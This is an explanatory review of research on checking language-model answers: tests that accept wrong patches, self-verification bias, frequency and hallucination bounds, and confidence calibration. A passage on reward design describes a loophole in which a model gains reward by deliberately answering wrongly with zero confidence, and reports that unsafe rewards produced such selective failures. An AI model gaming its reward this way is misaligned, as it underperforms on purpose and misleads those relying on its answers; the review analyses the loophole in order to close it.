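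Estimates of how often wrong code passes its tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early study in which 12.75% of 251 patches, or proposed code changes, were wrong but passed the tests, and a later one in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model's patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. The researchers then used another program to search for new tests that the reference solution passed but the model's patch failed. For 58.2% of the issues, there was still a passing patch for which the program found no such test.

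The loss is 26.8% of all the issues, or about 32% of the passing patches. Ma and colleagues mistakenly describe it as 26.8% of the passing patches. The estimate could be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the reference solution where the issue doesn't specify what should happen. It could also be too low, because the search may have missed faults.

Thorough tests leave far fewer errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that had passed the available tests for programming-contest problems but differed from the reference solutions. Only four (1.85%) failed the contest site's full hidden test suite. Contest organizers design their tests to catch wrong solutions, and contest problems, unlike most software issues, have precisely defined inputs and outputs.

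Coding agents often write their own tests, and these can also reject correct code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 82,579 patches for 619 issues. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, so any wrong patch those tests missed was counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest rate, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% and accepted 66.8%.

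Opus 5's tests are a better filter here than GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter ones. Suppose half of a set of patches are correct and every wrong patch that the tests don't reject passes. Keeping only the patches that pass Opus 5's tests would leave 40% of the set, of which 83% would be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would leave 31%, of which 81% would be correct.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests was for an issue in the web server Caddy about a setting that lists several network addresses. The test didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that failed the official tests, which do check it. It also required an error message for an empty list, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a correct patch.

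A formal specification can cover every input instead of a sample, but someone has to write it. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification and software to verify code against it, its patches passed the hidden tests for 95% of the issues on average, and nearly all of those also passed verification. When the model had to write its own specification, its success rate stayed at about 85%. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, mostly because the others left out part of the required behavior, which means code can satisfy them and still fail to fix the problem.

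### A second verdict from the same model

Many systems have a language model judge the answer instead of using proofs or tests. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran such a system on about 3,800 open problems in mathematics and computer science, using a language model to check proofs written in ordinary prose. They selected 485 outputs that the system had flagged as promising and estimate that about 214 solved the problem. The failures included invalid arguments, missing assumptions and proofs of weaker claims than the problem required. The estimate relies partly on model judgments. Nobody systematically reviewed the unflagged outputs, so the study can't show how much a flag raised the chance of a solution.

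*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models pass their own wrong answers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. At that rate, a pass would raise an answer's chance of being right from 50% to only 58%, even if the model accepted every right answer.

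Leniency alone doesn't explain why the models accepted their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from the other five, without saying which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

Even when a model couldn't see its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time on a second try. Such repeated errors also limit how well agreement across attempts indicates accuracy.

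Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model find a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, such as which side of the image shows an abnormality. A new run of the model then reported that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the report into a verdict. In a first trial, this check withdrew approval from 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and from 12% of the right ones. The second run added information because the model had to report a specific observation that could contradict the answer, rather than make another overall judgment.

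On text questions, the value of self-checking depends on the kind of error. Phalod also measured Qwen 7B's error rates on the highest-scoring half of its answers. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 12% of those answers were wrong when ranked by P(True), a self-check, compared with 36% when ranked by average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rates were 35% and 39%.

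### A second verdict from another model

A different model may not share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checks by a model from another family often help more than self-checks. It also suggests that as models get stronger, they become worse at checking their own answers and better at checking those from other families.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini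 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model. Song also couldn't verify some of the same-model records.

Using a different model did little to improve fact-checking when every judge read the same evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims with fixed sets of passages. One small model was right on 186 claims when it judged each one once, while a majority vote over five readings was right on 196.

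The researchers also tried a more elaborate check with the same model. Two runs quoted passages for or against the claim, a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and a third run judged what each quotation showed without seeing the first two runs' interpretations. Any verdict from this process replaced the original one. The final verdicts were right on 195 claims, about as many as the simple vote got right at a similar cost.

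In the study, confirmation by the elaborate check was a useful sign that the single judge's verdict was accurate. The judge had declared 203 claims supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence. The check reached the same verdict on 132 of them, and 86% of those verdicts were right, compared with 55% of the judge's verdicts on the other 71. When the check reached a different verdict, it was right on 16 claims, the judge was right on 7, and neither was right on 11, so the check was right in fewer than half of the disagreements.

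Having a model from another developer make the final judgment didn't help. In a version with a larger model, 79% of the verdicts were right when the same model made the final judgment and 77% when another developer's model did. In an earlier test on 100 other claims, where one model filled every role, the elaborate check gave 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims that the single judge also got wrong.

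Checks can also discard good evidence. A companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), examined 34 claims that the team's system had wrongly labeled "not enough information". In 33 cases, the system had already retrieved all the evidence it needed. The model had given no definite verdict on 15 of these, and automatic rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. For one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

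## Are claims that are common in the training data more likely to be right?

Language models more reliably recall facts that appear often in their training data. Frequency is a weaker guide to whether a particular answer is true, because people often repeat false claims.

### Counting a claim

Researchers can count how often a claim appears in a model's training data only if they have that data, and most developers don't release it. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used RedPajama-INCITE, one of the few good model families whose weights and training corpus are both public. Even so, they had to leave out the books in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus because of copyright restrictions.

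Reading that much text for every phrase would take too long, so they built an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Communist Manifesto" are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find and count them with fewer than a hundred look-ups.

This method misses paraphrases because it counts exact wording. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 44% of five-token sequences never appear in the corpus, although many are ordinary English. A looser method counts the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a claim, such as "Fight Club" and "David Fincher". It allows for different wordings but ignores how the two are related. The false claim that Brad Pitt directed the film would also get a high count, because he starred in it, and a page that denies a claim counts as much as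 a page that asserts it.

### How recall rises with frequency

A 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models answer questions less accurately when the people or things involved are rare in the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this relationship throughout training in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They studied OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training corpus, Dolma, and copies of the model from many stages of training. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages with prompts such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:" and estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object.

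The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak after 10,000 training steps. It rose to 0.95 after 30,000 steps and was 0.93 at 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and then hardly changed.

Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well than these correlations suggest. For each language, Liu and colleagues picked the best frequency cutoff and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below it. The accuracy of these predictions ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English it was 82%, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been nearly as accurate.

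A count in one language can also miss what a model learned in another. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to English, where the same facts were common. Many of these cases involve categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so some may have been lucky guesses.

All the facts in this study are true, so it shows that a model learns common truths more reliably than rare ones, but not whether common answers are more likely to be true. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that, using answers from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On open questions, the frequency of phrases in the question had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and answer probability did better on every question set. The most common outputs were often wrong, partly because they were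 stock phrases. When the model had to take its answer from a supplied passage, common answers were right more often, but this link was noticeably weaker under a more lenient grading rule.

Combining frequency with answer probability helped a little. On sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding frequency to a small decision tree raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. However, the NQ-Open results varied widely between random splits of the data, and a simple cutoff on answer probability reached 64.2% there. The counts also seem to have helped partly by identifying outputs such as "Q:", which aren't answers.

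### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts are also the basis of a mathematical argument about how often models make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The argument doesn't apply to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

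Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements, each giving one person's birthday, and all of them are true. Twenty million people appear once, and ten million appear eight times each. The once-seen share is:

once-seen share = facts that appear exactly once ÷ all training statements

People who appear only once in this corpus account for 20% of all mentions, counting repeats, but two-thirds of the people mentioned.

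The argument starts with the missing mass, which is the chance that the next statement from the same source would give a birthday that isn't in the corpus. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, sets it equal to the once-seen share. If you remove a random statement from the corpus and look for the same birthday in the rest, it will be absent 20% of the time, whenever the person appeared only once. The next statement from the source should give a new birthday about as often.

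For the second step, Kalai and Vempala use a different kind of calibration from the one in earlier sections. They compare how often a model produces statements with how often the source does, rather than comparing a score with how often answers are right. They group all possible statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, its probability for each statement equals the source's average probability for the statements in that group. Because about 20% of the source's statements would be new, a calibrated model has to devote at least roughly 20% of its output to birthdays it has never seen.

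Finally, the model can't tell which unseen birthdays are true. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), so nearly all of this output is false. The full result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

false-statement rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The false-statement rate is the chance that a statement generated by the model is false. Miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference, over all sets of statements, between the model's probability for the set and the probability it would have if the model were calibrated. The training data contains n statements, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number s describes how rare true statements are, with at most e^(−s) of them for every false one.

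The term with s is tiny for elaborate claims such as academic citations, which can be false in vastly more ways than they can be true. For birthdays, with one true date for every 364 false ones and δ at 1%, it is 0.82, so the bound is useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that works for birthdays. It also covers models that respond to questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%:

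error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration

Here w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Miscalibration has a simpler definition based on a single probability cutoff. In the example, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, minus any miscalibration. A calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time if people come up in questions as often as they do in the source. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time.

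These errors concern people who are missing from the corpus, not those who appear once. The number of people who appear once only indicates how many are missing. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about the kinds of facts that usually appear several times, such as references to published papers. Invented citations may have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything.

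Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that, calibrated or not, any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones. A badly miscalibrated model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything.

### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the once-seen share directly. They first used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the previous one. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A typical error would be naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the false-statement rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This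 doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration rose too.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training set.

To test the role of miscalibration, Miao and Kearns repeated some of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the false-statement rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing prompts about particular people stayed roughly level, although it would have kept improving slowly under normal training. Miao and Kearns attribute the drop in false statements to the model writing more often about facts it had learned well and guessing less. That helps when a model writes freely,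 but it doesn't teach the model facts it has never seen, such as the birthday of a person missing from its training data.

Timing also mattered. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased them. The experiments support the predicted link between false statements and facts seen only once, but they don't show that making a model less calibrated reliably makes it more truthful. The bound doesn't predict this either, since miscalibration only lowers the minimum error rate, and a model can still make more errors than that.

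A model isn't always guessing blindly when it states a fact missing from its training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because in science some are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' original training data ended. Training sets with more facts that appeared exactly once led to more correct proposals. In their theory, if each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make one false statement per discovery on average. A claim's absence from the training data is therefore stronger evidence against it if it gives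 someone's birthday than if it proposes a chemical formula.

### Calibrated but wrong

A model can be well calibrated and still make many false statements. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Whichever date it picks has an answer probability of 0.27% and is right 0.27% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, in the ordinary sense as well, but it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

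Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw only one of those dates would have no sign that it was a guess.

### Popular falsehoods

The bound assumes that the training data are true. *Innovation* defines a "fact" as anything the source contains, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, all of Wikipedia's statements count as facts, including any false ones. Real training data contain many errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce some of them.

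*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives the example "If you crack your knuckles, you will get arthritis." Suppose 300 pages in a corpus assert this and 100 deny it. A model that reproduced these proportions would repeat the myth about 75% of the time. The errors would come from repeated claims in its training data, not from gaps in it, so the false answer would have a high frequency and a high answer probability, and the model would tend to give it across attempts. Many of the 300 pages may also have copied one another. The frequency of a claim is therefore evidence that people write it, but is evidence that it is true only to the extent that people tend to get such things right.

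TruthfulQA tests models on questions about common myths. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach human performance on a version that offers one true and one false answer. But models could achieve some of that performance without knowing the facts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's style, such as its length and how many negative words it contains. It never saw the questions, yet it labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly. True answers to questions about myths often deny something, and the number of negative words was the most useful feature. The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which a small language model trained on the answer options alone reached 83%.

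Other evidence that models have improved doesn't depend on answer options. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The chatbots in Full Fact's test also avoided the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But developers can look for these well-known falsehoods and train against them. An error that is common only in writing about a specialist subject is harder to find, and a model may still repeat it.

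## Does a model's confidence follow its evidence, and can it be trained to?

When a search gives a model a new page, the model's confidence should change as much as its chance of being right does. Models that haven't been trained to do this often become more confident as they get more text, and they can stay confident when the text is false. Training improves this considerably, but mainly for questions and evidence similar to those used in training.

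### Changing the evidence but not the question

An evaluator can test whether a model's confidence follows its evidence by asking the same question with different sets of evidence and comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. Comparing different questions is less informative, since a model may be more confident about one question just because it is easier.

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li and colleagues define an evidence state as a question together with the evidence shown to the model. Their standard, evidence-state calibration, sets two requirements for the confidence a model forms before it answers. First, across all states with the same confidence, the average chance of a right answer must equal that confidence. Second, when the same question comes with different evidence, confidence must change by as much as the chance of a right answer does.

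Because one answer can't show how likely a model is to be right in a given state, Li and colleagues had the model answer ten times in each state and used the share of right answers as its success rate. Sufficiency measured this way is a matter of degree, unlike the yes-or-no label for sufficient context, and can differ between models that know different things. With ten answers, if the true chance is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

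The second requirement is necessary because a model can be calibrated while ignoring its evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly after reading one page and an 80% chance after reading a second. If it states 50% confidence both times, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right. But an operator can't use this confidence to tell when the model has read enough, because any confidence cutoff would either release both answers or withhold both.

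Li and colleagues split the squared error of a confidence score to separate the two problems:

mean squared error = error between questions + error within questions

The first part compares each question's average confidence with its average success rate. The second measures how far confidence fails to move with success among the states of the same question. For the two states in the example, different confidences give these errors:

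| Confidence in the two states | Between questions | Within questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30% and 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the second row is ten points overconfident in both states, but its confidence follows the evidence exactly.

### Training on varied evidence

Li and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions. MIMIC contains hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases, MedQA contains exam cases that need a diagnosis, and MuSiQue contains questions that need three linked facts. For each question, the researchers showed each model different combinations of test results or paragraphs. They asked it to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and used the probability it gave to answering now as its confidence. Their method, SuffiCE, fine-tunes a model so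 that this probability matches its success rate.

Training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. The Brier score here compares confidence with success rates instead of single outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the scores in earlier sections. Simply rescaling the untrained model's probabilities could have achieved much of the largest reductions. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, rescaling lowered the score from 0.197 to 0.099, and training with SuffiCE lowered it to 0.078. Rescaling can't improve the ranking that AUROC measures, so the gains in AUROC came from training.

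Li and colleagues also asked the untrained models to state their chance of answering correctly. The table compares this stated confidence with the trained confidence. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence match changes in success between states of the same question, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained | Change correlation, stated | Change correlation, trained |
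|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MuSiQue | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Stated confidence followed the evidence only loosely. One reason is that models can become more confident when given more text, even if the evidence is no better. For example, one MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion chose as an arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, a second names Ali as the first convert, and a third names the arbitrator. On questions like this, the untrained model's probability of answering at that point averaged 0.71 after the first two paragraphs, although the model was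 right only 6% of the time. After training, the probability averaged 0.16.

A MedQA case about a newborn with a blocked bowel shows both the improvement and its limits. The X-ray reveals a blockage but not its cause, which the biopsy identifies. The figures are for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
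| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The trained confidence rises only when the biopsy arrives, but with the history alone it is still 30 points too high.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was worse on every measure when Li and colleagues trained it only on complete evidence than when they varied the evidence, even with the same number of training steps. They also trained Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates. The largest matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimate on Brier score, which suggests that much of the skill is in judging the evidence, and that another model can do this equally well.

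The gains carried over only partly to other questions. Training Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA raised its AUROC on MIMIC from 0.69 to 0.75 but worsened its Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167. An operator could still use such a model to rank evidence states on the new questions, but would have to recalibrate its confidence before using it as a probability.

### When the evidence is false

All the evidence in that study was genuine. False evidence is a harder test, because it can look sufficient while making a correct answer less likely.

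*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compares missing evidence with false evidence on the same questions. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage gave an answer, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "Anne Archer" in place of the singer Tami Lynn, and four others gave none, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false one and only 3% were right. Telling the models to reason first about whether the passages contained enough information lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

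The models had little chance of detecting the error, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. The prompt also told them to use only the supplied passages, so they repeated the false answer partly because they were following instructions. A stricter procedure made a model abstain if its answer conflicted with the one it confidently gave from memory. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the right answers when the passages were genuine.

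Abstention is only an indirect sign of confidence, but the two are closely linked. In 11,000 trials, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty was.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured stated confidence. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the added passages supported wrong answers, AUROC fell by 9% for one model and 16% for the other, and calibration got much worse, but average confidence stayed about the same. When the added passages were irrelevant, AUROC fell by almost as much and average confidence rose.

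Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that taught them to judge how useful each passage was before answering. This reduced expected calibration error by 10.9% on questions like those in training and by 8.0% on others. One of their rules is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when it retrieves a contradictory passage, which helps only if its knowledge is more reliable than the passages.

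### Conflicts between memory and documents

A model may repeat a document's false claim even when it can answer correctly from memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave models sets of linked facts in which the facts leading to the answer were wrong, though the models could also use their own knowledge. On questions they had answered correctly without any documents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0% when given these facts. Llama abstained on about two-thirds of these questions and gave a wrong answer on about 20%.

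The models did considerably better when they first stated what they knew. Pham Van and Tran asked them for notes that confirmed, contradicted or added to the supplied facts. They repeated the request six times and measured agreement by counting how often each note came up. With these notes, Qwen answered 67.0% of the same questions correctly and Llama 32.2%.

Pham Van and Tran also show why we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether to trust the document or the model's memory. As with an outside check, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the document is right, rather than memory, by how much more likely the evidence is if the document is right than if memory is.

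Suppose the document is right twice as often as memory in such conflicts, so the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the document. If a large disagreement is equally likely whichever source is right, observing one doesn't change the odds. But suppose the model also produces the same note in all six runs, and this is five times as likely when memory is right as when the document is. The odds are then 5 to 2 in favor of memory, which makes it the better choice.

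The existing method AdaCAD gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the documents were wrong, this change averaged 0.375 if Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, so its size gave almost no information about which source to believe. On the questions Llama could answer from memory, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70%.

The prior odds depend on where the documents come from. A company's checked manuals deserve more trust than random web pages, so no fixed rule suits both. Pham Van and Tran's system takes the share of reliable documents as a setting. It beat the best alternative at every tested mixture of right and wrong documents, but they gave it the true share, which an operator would have to estimate.

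### Confident wording

An earlier answer in a conversation can also affect a model, even if nothing supports that answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory and put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation. One version stated the answer flatly and another added "but I'm not sure", with the same passages supplied in both.

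Some of these passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. When Gemma was given such passages, a flatly stated wrong answer earlier on lowered its abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, compared with no earlier answer. Gemma repeated the wrong answer on 160 of the 383 questions on which it had abstained when there was no earlier answer.

That comparison combines the effect of tone with the effect of having an earlier answer at all. Comparing the hedged and flat wordings isolates the effect of tone. Among the definite answers the four models gave with these passages, 58.6% repeated the earlier answer when it was hedged and 81.8% when it was stated flatly.

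When the passages contained the right answer, the tone of an earlier answer made little difference to three of the models. The fourth, Nemotron, repeated an earlier wrong answer 7.5% of the time when it was hedged and 27.5% of the time when it was stated flatly. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% with no earlier answer to 57.2% with a flatly stated one.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested how models responded when a user insisted on a wrong answer and asked them to confirm it. This lowered Nemotron's accuracy to 40.3%. But when the passages didn't contain the answer, it raised the abstention rate by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5. The request for confirmation may explain part of that increase, because a model that said it couldn't confirm the answer was counted as abstaining.

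Confidence also depends on who appears to have given an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user had given them but as high as 60% when the model had. Unrelated changes in context can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated the same partial reasoning higher on average when the prompt included extra context.

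### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards, on topics or types of problem left out of the training set. Training may not account for the whole increase, because the models wrote their earlier predictions as numbers, while the later ones came from an added component that reads the network's internal activity.

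Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with how concentrated each model's answers were:

concentration = 1 − entropy ÷ ln(number of options)

Concentration is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Concentration is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%, but the model's accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

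On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy, but the arithmetic test problems were much closer to the training problems than the medical ones were. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed concentration more closely than accuracy.

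Training of this kind may therefore miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, its answers about both are equally consistent. Qwen reliably chose the same wrong option on many of the medical questions, so its accuracy on those was near zero, but its trained confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, on any medical question. On questions similar to those it was trained on, a model can learn which topics it gets wrong, but that knowledge doesn't seem to carry over to unrelated topics.

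A model's internal activity can contain some information about these errors, since the classifiers in *Too Consistent to Detect* detected many of them. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models or longer reasoning might make more of that information usable.

### Other ways to train stated confidence

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) train a model to state its confidence based on how often its sampled answers agree. They sample 100 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use answers marked right or wrong to convert each group's share into a probability of being right. They then fine-tune the model to add a label such as "high confidence" to its answer. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU from 0.55 to 0.74. The answers with the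 highest confidence were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% before training, but overall accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

After training, the model can express in one answer a level of confidence that would otherwise take many samples to measure. The method also has the same main weakness as measuring agreement between samples, because if a model gives the same wrong answer in 98 of 100 attempts, any training example built from that answer will probably label it with high confidence.

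*Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* instead builds the trade-off between coverage and accuracy into fine-tuning. Other researchers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on its answers. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right encourages guessing and gives no credit for reporting doubt.

Using the Brier score alone as a penalty creates a loophole. A model with a 60% chance of being right that states 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24. It can get 0, the highest possible reward, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

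*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) closes this loophole by adding one point for a right answer. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If a model has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is now p². At 60%, that is 0.36, while a deliberate error still earns at most 0. The model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

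Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Adding a point for a right answer isn't always enough to remove that incentive. Suppose a model that reports confidence c earns 1 + ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.30 when it has an 80% chance of being right, but −0.19 when it has a 50% chance. In the second case, it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence, which earns about 0. They found that training with unsafe rewards can produce such selective failures on realistic question sets. The formula behind the Behavioral Alignment Score is safe by their criteria, though it pushes models toward underconfidence.

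Even a safe reward can't give a model information it lacks. If a model can't detect any difference between its right and wrong answers, it gets the most reward by giving them all the same confidence.

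## What must be assumed about evidence, truth and calibration?

Well-supported answers could be more accurate by definition. Suppose support means the probability that an answer is true given the evidence, and that this probability matches real frequencies. Answers with 80% support are then right 80% of the time, and answers with 60% support are right 60% of the time, whatever the evidence is. Under this definition, a test can only check the measure of support, so if accuracy fell as support rose, the evaluator would conclude that someone had worked out the probabilities wrongly.

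*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, explains that Bayesian intervals are calibrated when the data are simulated from the statistician's own model. If a program draws a true value from the statistician's starting assumptions and then simulates data from that value, the resulting 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Real data don't come from that model, so the intervals' calibration on real data has to be checked.

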